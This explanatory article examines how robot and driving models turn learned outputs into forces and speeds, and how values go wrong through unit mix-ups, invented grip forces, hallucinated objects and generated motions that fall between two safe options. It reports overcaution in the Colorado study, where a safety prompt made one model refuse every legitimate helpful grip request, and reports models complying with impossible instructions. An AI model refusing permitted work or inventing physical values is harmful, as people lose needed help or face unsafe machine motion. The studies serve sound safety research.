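# Why AI-controlled machines act on wrong force and speed values, and how engineers guard against it

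## How a model's output becomes a force or a speed

Engineers used to hand-write nearly all the rules and equations that moved robots and vehicles. Many machines now get their forces, speeds and manoeuvres from learned models, which are programs trained on examples such as recordings of people steering a robot arm. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn is using one such model, NVIDIA's GR00T 2, for automation in server manufacturing, as Docca reported in *Practice Makes Precise* (2026). Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo has covered 200 million miles without a driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

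A model's output reaches the moving part through a control pipeline, the chain of stages that leads from sensor readings through the model's decision to the signal that drives a motor or a brake. The model is usually a policy, a learned function that maps what a machine observes to what it does next. Each stage passes numbers to the next, most of them with no indication of how reliable they are.

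### One command from camera to motor

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robotics, uses a similar task as its running example. Cameras provide images, encoders in the joints measure angles, and the current in each motor indirectly indicates how hard the joint is working. But ordinary images don't measure distance directly, depth cameras have trouble with glass and shiny surfaces, and a cup's weight and friction can't be determined from a picture. The readings also arrive at different rates and with different delays.

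Software then combines the readings into a state estimate, its best current figures for where the cup and the gripper are. It puts the measurements into one coordinate frame, lines them up in time and fills gaps with a model of how things move. When the hand blocks the wrist camera's view of the cup, the software keeps using the cup's last known position until the camera sees it again. The estimate depends on correct measurements of where each camera sits relative to the arm. If a camera has slipped sideways by a centimetre, the cup's estimated position will be a centimetre off but look just as precise as before.

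The policy, or in older systems a hand-written planner, uses this estimate to select the next move. Many learned policies skip the explicit estimate and work directly from the images and joint angles. Either way, the choice depends on the scene not having changed since the sensors measured it. The policy often outputs a unitless number on the model's own scale, so a decoding step has to convert it to metres, radians or newtons. This arithmetic doesn't check whether the move is sensible, and it relies on the conversion figures being the right ones for the robot.

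The decoded target goes to the low-level controller, which needs the frame (whether "forward" means along the table or along the gripper), the timing, and the rule for updating the target, as well as a number and a unit. For a gripper at 0.10 m along some axis, an absolute target of 0.12 m and a relative move of +0.02 m specify the same position, as Gao and colleagues point out. A controller that treated the absolute 0.12 m as a relative move would move the gripper toward 0.22 m.

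At this stage the position turns into a force. A common control law, here for a single joint, is

$$u = K\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) + B\,(\dot q_{\text{target}} - \dot q) + f$$

where $q$ is the measured joint angle, $\dot q$ its rate of change, $K$ a stiffness, $B$ a damping factor, $f$ a correction for gravity, friction or contact loads, and $u$ the resulting torque, or turning force. The first term acts like a spring stretched between where the joint is and where it should be. In free air the joint moves, the gap closes and the torque fades. If the arm is up against a table or somebody's hand, the gap stays open and the torque stays on. With a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian and a gap of 0.05 radians, the spring term is 10 newton-metres, which half a metre from the joint makes a steady push of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water. A position command is therefore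 also a force command whenever something is in the way, and a stiffer controller pushes harder for the same error.

The motor's electronics convert the torque into current, within any limits the manufacturer built in. Then the sensors measure the result and the cycle starts again. This feedback is good at closing the gap between the arm and its target, but it can't correct a wrong target. If the target lies ten centimetres to the left of the cup, a good controller moves the gripper accurately to that point. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an attempt can end, with the gripper closed on empty air while the controller logs a completed trajectory and the planning software's calls all return without an error.

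### Three common designs

The learned model can be used at different points in this chain. In the design closest to a chatbot, a language model writes text that other software acts on. This may be a plan, a call to a ready-made skill, a few lines of code or a single number such as a grip force. A vision-language model (VLM) can do the same, but takes images as well as text as input. SayCan, an early system of this type, combined a language model's proposals with scores for what the robot could do. In the current form, which NVIDIA showed at a robotics conference in November 2026, AI agents write readable code for robots, or run GR00T 2's skills in sequence and recover from errors.

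The text is easy to inspect, but problems arise when it is used to control a machine. If the model writes "40", the software reads it in whatever unit its programmer assumed. A reader also can't tell from the text whether the model derived the number or made it up, as can happen with friction values.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions, with no text in between. It often does this several times a second. The closely related world action model predicts how the scene will look together with the motions that will bring it about, as NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* explains. GR00T 2, a world action model, succeeded on average 71% of the time across 50 tasks with one demonstration per task, and 95% with five, according to Docca. A VLA's directness makes failures harder to diagnose. Liu and colleagues note that when a VLA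 motion fails, the operator has very little evidence of whether the model misperceived the scene or generalised badly, or the arm executed a good command poorly.

Self-driving cars have mostly been built with a modular design, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes in its classical form. Perception detects objects and estimates their positions and velocities. Prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, planning generates a trajectory for the car, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Perception and prediction commonly use learned models. Engineers can examine and replace each module separately. However, modules often pass on only selected values, such as position, velocity and acceleration, and errors accumulate from one module to the next, as *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) observes. If perception underestimates a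 cyclist's speed by 2 m/s, a three-second forecast places the cyclist six metres behind where they will actually be, and the planner may steer for a gap that will have closed. High detection scores also don't guarantee good driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that developers may tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to planning.

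End-to-end systems address this by training the whole chain around the final driving behaviour. In the purest version, a single network turns camera pixels into steering. Waymo (2026) rejects the pure version, arguing that it is hard to see how it reaches a decision. Waymo has a commercial stake in this argument, since some of its rivals are pursuing single end-to-end systems. Its own design is a mixture. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features, alongside a driving vision-language model. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows a further component that then outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users. A separate onboard AI layer monitors every trajectory that the driving system proposes.

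*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) describes another way to combine modular and end-to-end planning, in which a production car computer runs both planners side by side. In one recorded moment, the modular planner's trajectory continues straight while the end-to-end planner's trajectory slows and turns right, and another module has to arbitrate between them.

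### Decoding: from a token to metres

A language model produces tokens, the word fragments in its vocabulary, which must be converted into numbers before a robot arm can act on them. *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this that many later systems share or adapt. OpenVLA is an open-source vision-language-action model (VLA) with seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. For each camera image and instruction, it outputs seven numbers that specify the change in the gripper's position, the change in its orientation, and whether it opens or closes.

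To make these numbers look like words, Kim and colleagues treated each of the seven dimensions separately. They discarded the most extreme 1% of the training values at either end and divided the remaining interval into 256 equal bins. Without this trimming, a few extreme movements would have stretched the interval and made every bin coarser. They then overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary so that each stood for one bin, and the model could choose a motion the same way it chose the next word. An earlier Google model, RT-2, had also used 256 bins, and one version wrote the bin numbers as text. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* and found that this kind of binning was still the most common approach in VLAs.

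Going back the other way takes one line. Training software usually shrinks every dimension to a common scale from −1 to 1, and Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, give the formula that undoes it. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$a = q_{01} + \frac{\tilde a + 1}{2}\,(q_{99} - q_{01})$$

where $\tilde a$ is the model's output, $a$ is the physical quantity, and $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data.

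If the output is 0.5 and the robot's range is ±0.05 m per step, the output decodes to the point three quarters of the way from −0.05 to 0.05, which is 0.025, so the gripper moves 2.5 cm. If the software mistakenly loads another robot's range of ±0.20 m, the same output decodes to 0.10 m. At ten steps a second, the arm then travels at 1.0 m/s instead of a gentle 0.25 m/s. The wrong range also increases the force if something blocks the arm. For the joint described earlier, with the gripper half a metre out, a blocked move of 2.5 cm corresponds to a gap of about 0.05 radians and a push of 20 newtons, while 10 cm corresponds to 0.2 radians and 80 newtons.

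*Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (2026) shows that decoding with another dataset's range can also reverse the direction of a motion when the ranges are not centred on zero. For example, an output of −0.2 decodes to 2.8 cm forward on a range from −0.02 to 0.10 m, but to 5.2 cm backward on a range from −0.10 to 0.02 m.

This mix-up is easy to make because the ranges are stored outside the model. The training framework in *VLA Foundry* (2026), for example, keeps them in a small statistics file beside the data. Tai (2026) points out in *Same Weights, Different Robot* that two robots can therefore run identical weights, receive identical images and compute identical outputs, and still move differently. A safety review that certifies only the weights would pass both. Tai argues that this is more than an ordinary configuration error, because anything that changes the command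 reaching the controller is part of the policy. Tai adds that an engineer can catch the mismatch before the robot moves by calculating it from the two sets of range figures. In the example above, the difference is 7.5 cm per step at an output of 0.5. Tai's argument seems right, although the calculation only helps someone who knows which range was intended.

Making every range wide would not solve the problem because, as Hong and colleagues point out, a wide range magnifies the model's ordinary errors. An error of 0.1 on the model's scale becomes half a centimetre with a range of ±0.05 m and two centimetres with ±0.20 m.

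Newer models often move the robot without using bins. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about five billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. The model generates real-valued motions through flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a motion, here in five passes. Each motion is a chunk of 50 consecutive steps. A word in the prompt determines whether the steps are joint angles or gripper poses. If they are poses, a further calculation called inverse kinematics finds the joint angles that would produce them. A simple spring-and-damper controller then tracks the targets.

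Unlike bins, which stop at the 99th percentile, this design's real-valued outputs have no limit unless the designers add one. An output of 1.4 on the ±0.05 m robot would decode to 7 cm. Chunks also lengthen the time between observations, because the robot carries out 15 or 25 steps of a chunk before the model's next one takes over. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so they rely on one set of observations for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of motion, plus the delay of computing it. The heavier UR5e arms run at 20 steps a second, which makes it 0.75 or 1.25 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s covers more than 30 cm in 1.25 seconds.

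### How a value goes wrong

Even when decoding is perfect, the model's output can be a bad number. A common reason is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. This difference isn't always visible in the camera image. Kim and colleagues ran a compressed version of OpenVLA on a graphics chip where it produced only 1.2 commands a second, while the training recordings came from a controller running at five. The arm, table and objects were familiar, but the arm moved differently at the lower command rate.

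A hallucination is an output with no basis in the actual scene, as when a VLM lists an obstacle on an empty table and the arm swerves to avoid it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, told Axios that even the best models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate. An action hallucination is a generated motion that breaks physical or environmental constraints when the robot carries it out, such as a path that runs through the tabletop.

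A model's confidence scores are more useful for catching doubtful outputs if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a model gives each of 100 grasps a 90% chance of holding, it is well calibrated if about 90 hold and overconfident if only 60 do. With an overconfident model, a rule such as "lift only above 85%" offers much less protection than it appears to. (Roboticists also speak of calibrating a camera, which means measuring where it sits.) Gao and colleagues caution that learned state estimates come with no guarantee of calibrated uncertainty.

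By the time a wrong value reaches the motor, it is one of four kinds.

An *invented value* is one that is not based on anything the machine measured, though it may be correct by chance. For example, a VLM might output a grip force of 15 newtons for a carton without any information about the carton's weight or surface.

In a *misread situation*, the system misinterprets real measurements. For example, a perception module classifies a glass door as open space, so the planner selects a speed suited to open space.

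A *wrong scale or unit* turns a correct decision into a wrong motor command. The 0.5 that became 10 cm is one example. Similarly, a gripper that reads 40 newtons as 40 pounds-force squeezes more than four times as hard as intended.

The last kind of wrong value is *in range but wrong for the moment*. A speed of 0.25 m/s is fine for carrying a cup through free air but too fast for the final centimetre above the table. A chunk of motion that was right half a second ago may be wrong now because somebody has reached across.

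The four kinds of fault overlap, and a misread situation in particular often produces an ordinary-looking speed. They differ in what needs fixing. After a misreading, the machine's picture of the scene needs correcting. When a value is wrong for the moment, that picture was correct, at least when the sensors took it, and the fault lies in the choice of value or its timing. Checking only the size of a value will miss many faults of all four kinds. Most grippers can easily exert 15 newtons, and 10 cm per step is a normal move for the robot whose range it came from.

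Engineers use several defences, whose names recur across robotics and driving. A bound is a fixed range outside which software rejects a value or clips it to the nearest limit. A cap of 0.5 m/s would stop the 1.0 m/s reach and allow the 0.25 m/s one. A plausibility check tests a value against other evidence, such as a second sensor or a physical model. A claimed weight of 5 kg for the cup would fail if the motor currents showed the arm lifting it with hardly any effort. Redundancy is a second, separate way of obtaining a value or stopping the machine, such as a brake circuit that works when the main computer does not. A fallback is what the machine does after software refuses its normal command. An arm over a table may hold still, while a car in moving traffic may have to pull over.

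## Language models that invent a grip force, a push or an object

In *Exp-Force*, Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed a VLM a photograph of an opened box of Cheez-It crackers weighing 236 grams and asked how hard a robot's gripper should squeeze to lift it. The model answered 5.5 newtons, which was 2.75 times the force needed and crushed the box.

### From a photograph to a crushed box

To find out how wrong such answers are, Shang and colleagues first measured the force needed to hold each of 129 objects, mostly groceries and household items, which they sorted by shape, weight and fragility. Their gripper has two soft, ribbed fingers that bend around an object, with sensors for force and slip. In each lift, it started with a squeeze of 0.25 N and rose 5 cm over ten seconds, closing by about 2 mm whenever the object slipped. Because the grip tightened only after a slip, the last reading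 was close to the minimum force that holds the object. The researchers took the median of three lifts and rounded it up to the next quarter of a newton. The procedure failed on ten objects, including a drill and a bottle of bleach, so a person found the values for these by operating the robot remotely.

Three VLMs then estimated the force for each object from a single photograph, a description of the gripper and a reference image for scale. GPT-5.2 was off by 1.86 N on average, Gemini-3.1-Pro by 1.52 N and Gemini-3-Flash by 1.14 N. Errors of this size can exceed the correct force, since a champagne glass in the later robot tests needed 1.0 N.

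The models usually recognised the object. The trouble came in the next step, where they treated the grip as a textbook friction problem. If two fingers press on a box with a total force $F$, friction can hold up at most $\mu F$, where the friction coefficient $\mu$ describes how well the surfaces grip each other. The box stays up if this is at least its weight $W$, so the smallest sufficient force is

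$$F = \frac{W}{\mu}$$

The photograph doesn't show the weight $W$ or the friction coefficient $\mu$. For the cracker box, the model invented a coefficient of about 0.6, which isn't absurd for cardboard. A mass of 236 g weighs 2.3 N, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 3.9 N. The reasoning that Shang and colleagues quote doesn't account for the remaining 1.6 N of the model's 5.5 N. Either a guessed mass of about 340 g or a safety margin of roughly 40% would explain the difference.

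Even with the true weight and no margin, the formula would have given nearly twice the 2.0 N that was enough. A grip of 2.0 N holding a weight of 2.3 N implies an effective friction coefficient of about 1.16. This is higher than the cardboard's own coefficient because the soft fingers bend partly around the box and support it with their shape as well as with friction, which a formula for rigid bodies leaves out. Most of the 129 objects had an effective coefficient above 1 on this gripper, so even a model that used the correct handbook value would have made the gripper squeeze too hard.

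Exp-Force uses measured examples instead of the formula. A VLM first describes the object, and software uses the description and the photograph to find the six or seven most similar objects among those already measured. The VLM then receives their photographs, masses and measured forces together with the new photograph. For the cracker box, the model relied on a 612 g muffin box and a 133 g toothpaste box, which have similar smooth, flat cardboard, and the gripper lifted the crackers undamaged. With no object serving as its own example, the average error fell to 0.56 N for GPT-5.2, 0.46 N for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.43 N for Gemini-3.1-Pro, whose error was 72% lower than without examples.

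Most of the improvement seems to come from the measured forces, because they reflect how this gripper behaves. When the researchers deleted the description of the gripper from the prompts, the error grew by at most 0.034 N. The VLM itself seems to contribute less. It beat a plain average of the retrieved forces, but a small conventional network, built on a ready-made image encoder and trained on the same measurements, came within 0.50 N.

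Shang and colleagues then tried both methods on a robot with 30 new objects and five grasps for each, using Gemini-3-Flash. Without examples, the force was appropriate in 95 of 150 grasps (63%), too strong in 51 and too weak in 4. With examples, it was appropriate in 131 (87%), too strong in 2 and too weak in 17. The researchers inferred some outcomes from earlier trials instead of repeating the grasp. On a gripper with slip sensors, weak grasps are better than strong ones because the gripper can tighten its hold but can't repair a crushed box. Automatic tightening rescued every weak grasp when the researchers switched it on.

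Both success rates may be somewhat generous, though. A successful grasp counted as too strong if the force exceeded the measured minimum by 4 N or was more than three times as large. For the cracker box both limits come to 6 N, so the 5.5 N that crushed it would have passed. The examples also can't make up for information missing from the camera image. An opaque bottle looks the same full or empty, but needs a different grip force in each case.

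### Pushes in the wrong direction

Unlike a grip force, which is a single number, a push also has a direction, which a VLM can get wrong even when the amount of force is right. In *Unfettered Forceful Skill Acquisition with Physical Reasoning and Coordinate Frame Labeling* (2025), Xie, Conway and colleagues at the University of Colorado had Gemini 2.0 Flash choose three forces, three torques and a duration for each task. They prompted the model to estimate mass and friction and calculate from those estimates, much as the models did unprompted with the cracker box. The model took about 12 seconds to answer, and a force controller then carried out the answer.

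The four tasks were pushing a 0.5 kg bottle 10 cm across a table, pushing a 9 kg office chair 20 cm, opening the lid of a tool case, and closing it. A movement between 75% and 125% of the intended distance was a success. One between 25% and 75% earned half a mark, and anything else failed. The researchers drew coloured axes on the camera images so that the model could name directions. In one version, the axes were fixed to the robot's base, so one always pointed straight up. In a second, they turned with the wrist. A third used the wrist's axes but relabelled them, in quarter and half turns, to match the base's axes as closely as possible.

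| Camera views | Axes drawn on the image | Direction correct | Force correct | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Base | 65.0% | 61.3% | 30.0% |
| Head and wrist | Base | 80.0% | 66.3% | 51.3% |
| Head | Wrist | 42.5% | 67.5% | 28.8% |
| Head and wrist | Wrist | 32.5% | 68.8% | 18.8% |
| Head | Wrist, relabelled | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.0% |

Each row covers only 40 trials, so the difference between 51.3% and 50.0% means nothing. In the two middle columns, the force scores stay within about 11 points of each other, while the direction scores range from 32.5% to 80%. Changing the arrows drawn on the picture affects which way the model pushes, but not its estimate of how heavy a chair is. A second camera helped with the base axes, because it showed whether the lid was open or closed, but hurt with the wrist axes, which the model then had to reconcile across two views. The force scores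 are less reliable than the direction scores, because the researchers judged the force by eye whenever the direction was wrong.

These two kinds of error also have different consequences. A push that is too weak mostly leaves the job unfinished, which makes it obvious that the robot needs to push harder. When the team filled the bottle to 1 kg, twice its earlier mass, Gemini's first pushes were too weak and succeeded only 25% of the time. Success rose to 70% after one round of feedback from the robot's own data, and to 100% after three. Pushing harder doesn't correct a wrong direction. A 20 N push that is 45 degrees off delivers about 14 N along the intended line and 14 N sideways, and doubling the push doubles both. If the sign is wrong, the whole push goes backwards. On the lid, where the model had to choose an axis of rotation, written advice from a person raised success from 40% to 70%,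 but then stopped helping in some trials because the robot had moved into positions it couldn't recover from.

In a follow-up, *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) asked three VLMs for the forces needed to help someone by setting a dislocated wrist, massaging a neck or making a surgical incision, and to injure someone in the same places. They then gave the models Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and told them to stop if an answer might break it. Harmful answers fell from 53% to 19%, and helpful ones from 50% to 38%. In a second system, which chose only grip forces, harmful answers fell from 67% to 1.7% and helpful ones from 91% to 45%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from answering 73% of the helpful grip requests to none, while GPT 4.1 Mini still answered all of them.

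In the first system, a response counted as "helpful" if the model supplied a combined force and torque above a threshold of 5, whether or not that figure was right for a neck. The added rule had a more consistent effect on whether the models answered than on how hard they pushed. For the helpful tasks, Claude's average magnitude nearly doubled, from 9.4 to 18.5. A force limit in the controller, set from what a body can tolerate, would apply to every answer regardless of the prompt.

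### How much force a picture shows

These systems all estimate force in newtons from images, and it isn't obvious that an image contains enough information to do that. A fridge door and a cabinet door can swing through the same arc even though one takes much more force to open. Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, examined 13 models trained on images or video, including OpenVLA and other VLAs. They left each model unchanged and trained a very simple readout to predict measured force from its internal features. One set of recordings showed people opening drawers and doors with a force-measuring gripper, and the other showed a robot doing more than 140 tasks.

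The researchers separated three abilities: detecting contact, tracking how force changes during it, and recovering how large the force is. They found contact easy to detect, but on the robot recordings the readouts did only modestly better than a reference that knew the name of the task and saw no video. The readouts scored a moment of contact higher than a moment without contact in roughly 71% to 76% of comparisons, while the reference did so in 68%.

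Tracking was much weaker. The best correlation (1 is perfect) between predicted and measured force during a contact was 0.53 on the door and drawer recordings and 0.20 on the robot recordings. The models captured very little of the force's magnitude. The best model, a video encoder called V-JEPA, accounted for 17% of the variation in contact force, and on the doors and drawers most models did worse than always guessing the average. For the strongest tenth of forces in the door and drawer recordings, even the best readouts missed by more than 6 N, which is more than the force that crushed the cracker box.

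Training on robot data didn't reliably help. Tristram and colleagues compared four robot-trained models with the models they were built from, and only one tracked force better, on only one of the two datasets. Vision-language-action models came last. A likely reason is that a model can learn to imitate a demonstrated motion without representing the force behind it.

Training on the forces measured in the robot recordings raised V-JEPA's correlation on those recordings from 0.19 to 0.33 and its share of explained variation from 10% to 23%. When the same readout was applied to the doors and drawers, it followed the timing of the force to some extent but got its size badly wrong, because it kept the scale of the first robot's sensor. Decoding a motion with another robot's range causes the same kind of error. A simple readout can miss information that a larger network would find, so these figures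 are a lower limit on how much force information the models contain. They still fit the result from Austin, where measured forces from the right gripper accounted for most of the improvement.

### What force and touch sensing add

When an object begins to slip, it moves too little for an ordinary camera to detect, and by the time the slip is clearly visible, the object is falling and it is too late to react. In *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a VLA touch sensors, each of which films a soft pad from behind as it deforms, and trained it to relate those images to measured forces. Over seven tasks with 15 attempts each, success rose from 37.1% with ordinary cameras alone to 64.8% with touch added. The VLA never picked up a weight with tweezers without touch, but succeeded in a third of attempts with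 it. Success at grasping chocolate, which the VLA could usually do by sight alone, rose from 73.3% to 93.3%.

Having touch data seems to matter more than linking touch images to force, although Huang and colleagues credit the link. In their own comparison on a simpler policy, the success rate was 26.7% with ordinary cameras, 42.8% when the policy received touch images as extra pictures, and 47.6% when the touch data had been tied to force.

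A force sensor helps only if the policy can use its readings. Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues (2026), in *ForceVLA2*, compared six policies on five contact tasks, such as wiping a vase and assembling gears. Two VLAs without force sensing, π0 and π0.5, succeeded in 18% and 31% of attempts. With raw force readings added, π0 succeeded in 17%. ForceVLA2, which reads the force and also outputs a target force alongside each motion, reached 66%. The difference was clearest when something changed during the task. When the researchers turned the vase while the robot was wiping it, the other VLAs continued along their original path and often overloaded the arm. ForceVLA2 slid along the new surface, because its controller had a target force as well as a target position.

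Force measurements are useful in training too. *FACT* (2026) describes a robot model trained partly on recordings of human hands with force sensors. Leaving the force data out of that training noticeably hurt the model's later performance. But knowing the desired force doesn't guarantee a good grasp. In *VisForce*, Lee and Lim (2026) drew the current and desired force onto the camera image at each fingertip. Their robot hand squeezed harder as the desired force went up, yet it lifted an egg only 70% of the time and a toothpaste tube 80%.

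All of these systems needed training data with forces in it. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ForceHarness*, found a way to give force to a general model without retraining, in this case OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model needs seconds for each decision, far too long to control a contact. So it only chooses an action, such as "slide while pressing", and how hard to press. A fast routine then regulates the force and stops when something happens, for example when a plug drops into its socket. The routine works through the spring-like controller described earlier, by placing the target slightly beyond the hand's actual position:

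$$F \approx K\,(p_{\text{target}} - p), \qquad |p_{\text{target}} - p| \le L$$

where $K$ is the stiffness and $L$ a fixed limit on how far ahead the target may go. No routine can therefore build up more than about $K$ times $L$. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and a limit of 2 cm, that would be 10 N. The model cannot change the limit.

Afterwards, software converts the recorded forces into quantities the model can use. If the hand holds an object still, the vertical force divided by gravitational acceleration gives the object's mass. If the hand slides a fingertip across a surface, the sideways force divided by the pressing force gives the friction coefficient, and the software also estimates the coefficient's uncertainty. The VLM had to make up both mass and friction for the cracker box. The arm in the real-world tests had no force sensor at its wrist, and Sun and colleagues estimated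 force from the joint torques, whose zero point drifts as the arm moves. To correct for this drift, they reset the zero point before each contact made with an empty hand.

On six real-world tasks chosen because they depend on touch, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 3.3% of the time without force readings and force routines, and 90.0% with both. The comparison removed the two together, so the gain can't be credited to either alone. On seven simulated tasks with hidden weights, heights and locks, success rose less, from 62.1% to 96.4%, about the level of controllers that experts wrote for each task. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than the Gemini model in the Colorado tests, but on the real arm that extra capability didn't make up for missing information about what it was touching.

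### Plans for objects that are not there

A language model's plan can refer to objects that aren't in the room, and force sensing offers little protection against this, at least until the gripper closes on nothing. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models for this error with 2,574 prompts from two simulated household environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each model received a request and a written list of the objects in the scene, and had to write the robot's goals, such as the book being inside the carton, in a formal notation.

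The researchers created mismatches between the request and the scene by mentioning an absent object in the request, removing a needed object from the list, renaming listed objects with synonyms, or replacing the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene. They then counted how often the absent objects or the old names appeared in the model's goals.

| Change to the prompt | VirtualHome, lowest to highest model | BEHAVIOR, lowest to highest model |
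|---|---|---|
| Absent object mentioned in the request | 0% to 81.0% | 0% to 25.3% |
| Needed object removed from the list | 8.3% to 54.6% | 3.3% to 28.8% |
| Listed objects renamed | 7.2% to 36.6% | 0% to 21.4% |
| List taken from an unrelated scene | 20.1% to 70.7% | 0% to 25.7% |

Requests in VirtualHome, such as to write an email, are vaguer, so the model has to infer which objects the job involves and can more easily invent a computer that isn't there. The figures for renamed objects overstate the problem in one respect, since a model that writes "bucket" for a listed "pail" has identified the right object, but the robot's software may still find no object called "bucket".

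Most models in VirtualHome did worst on the unrelated scene, where the right response was to produce no plan. GPT-4o included the absent objects 60.9% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so more often with step-by-step thinking on (61.9%) than off (47.1%). When the researchers sent plans back with general advice to correct them, the rate for Gemma-2, a smaller model, fell only from 66.8% to 60.6%. It fell to 34.7% when they named the objects the model had invented.

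A program could catch these inventions by comparing every object in the plan with the list, but it would miss cases where a model substituted another object that was present. Asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, one model set the goal of turning on the shower. Another was asked to pick up and stroke a cat. Its output stated that there was no cat, but set the goal of picking up some clothes. Chakraborty and colleagues examined only the written goals, so their rates don't measure how often a robot would have done damage.

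These models were from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones also have trouble declining instructions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired photographs of real scenes with 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or question. Some named an object missing from the scene, such as a rubber duck, and others were impossible or ambiguous. With an ordinary prompt, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for planning robot actions, declined 16.5%.

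Better prompting raised the robotics model's score to 93.6%, so much of the failure seems to come from a habit of complying rather than an inability to see that the duck is missing. But every instruction in the set calls for refusal, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The score therefore doesn't measure how many sensible requests the same prompt would block. A one-paragraph safety rule had that effect in Colorado, where it stopped Claude from gripping a swollen wrist to check it for fractures.

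## Generated motions that fall between two safe ones

Better sensors would prevent many, but not all, of the errors described so far. In *Action Hallucination in Generative Visual-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) proved that a policy that generates motions from random noise, as many VLAs do, can produce a physically invalid motion even when it knows the exact state of the scene. This happens when a task has several good solutions with bad ones in between.

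In the paper's example, a robot has to get around a kitchen island to reach a microwave, and can pass it on the left or the right. To put numbers on this, suppose the policy chooses only how far to the side of the island's centre the robot passes. The robot passes 1 m to the left (−1) in half the training examples and 1 m to the right (+1) in the other half. It would hit the island anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5.

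### How a policy turns noise into a motion

The simplest way to train a policy is to minimise the squared error between its output and the demonstrated motion. With these examples, the output with the lowest error is the average of −1 and +1, which is 0, and the robot drives straight into the island. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robot arms. An arm can often reach a point with several different sets of joint angles, but the average of two such sets may not reach it.

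Diffusion and flow-matching policies can avoid this averaging by starting from random noise, so that different noise can lead to different motions. In flow matching, the training software takes a demonstrated motion $a$ and some noise $z$, and blends them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,a$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes from pure noise to the demonstrated motion. A network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the robot's observation, and learns to predict $a - z$, the direction from the noise to the motion. To generate a new motion, the software draws fresh noise and moves it a short way in the predicted direction, repeating this until $t$ reaches 1. The π0.7 model described earlier takes five such steps. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) mostly used nine in *Much Ado About Noising*. A diffusion policy, which learns to remove noise from motions, also generates them in several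 steps.

A policy that takes only one step always ends at 0 and hits the island. The starting noise contains no information about whether the example went left or right, so the best prediction at that point still points to the average.

When the network generates a motion in two steps, the first moves the robot's planned position halfway to 0. If the position is slightly to the right, it is now more likely to belong to a right-hand example than a left-hand one, so the second step moves it further right. A perfectly trained network turns a starting noise value $z$, drawn with a standard deviation of 1, into a final position of $\tanh(z)$, an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1. A starting value of 1 ends at 0.76, which clears the island, but a value of 0.1 ends at 0.10, which hits it. In total, 42% of the generated motions hit the island. With four steps, the curve is 11 times as steep at the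 centre and only 4% of the motions hit the island.

### Why some noise must lead to the middle

In Soh and Lim's formal version of action hallucination, an action is invalid if it takes the robot outside a defined set of safe states, whether it is a single command or a whole chunk of motion. The hallucination probability in a state $s$ is the share of noise that leads to such an action:

$$H(s) = \Pr_z\big[\pi(s,z)\ \text{is invalid in state}\ s\big]$$

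where $\pi(s,z)$ is the action that the policy generates from noise $z$.

Soh and Lim prove that this probability can't be zero. One noise value sends the robot left, and another sends it right. If the policy's output has no jumps, changing the noise gradually from the first value to the second also shifts the motion gradually from left to right, so at some point the motion must go through the island. A tiny change to the noise at that point changes the motion only slightly, and the robot still hits the island. A whole region of noise values therefore leads to collisions, and Soh and Lim call this region the seam. Random noise has some chance of landing in any region, however small, so the probability of a collision is above zero.

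The proof relies on several assumptions. The noise must come from a connected space and have some probability everywhere in it, as ordinary Gaussian noise does. The output must vary continuously with the noise. The safe actions must form at least two separate groups, with no continuous path of safe actions between them. Any invalid action must stay invalid if it changes by a small enough amount. The policy must generate actions in at least two of the safe groups.

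More data or a larger network can make the seam thinner but can't remove it while these assumptions hold, because none of them is about data quality or network size.

### How large the invalid share is

Soh and Lim also calculated a minimum for the invalid share. Suppose there are $M$ groups of safe actions, at least $2W$ apart, with a forbidden margin of width $W$ around each. Suppose also that changing the noise by one unit never changes the action by more than $L$, which mathematicians call being $L$-Lipschitz. Then

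$$H \ge \sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) + W/L\big) - p_i\Big]$$

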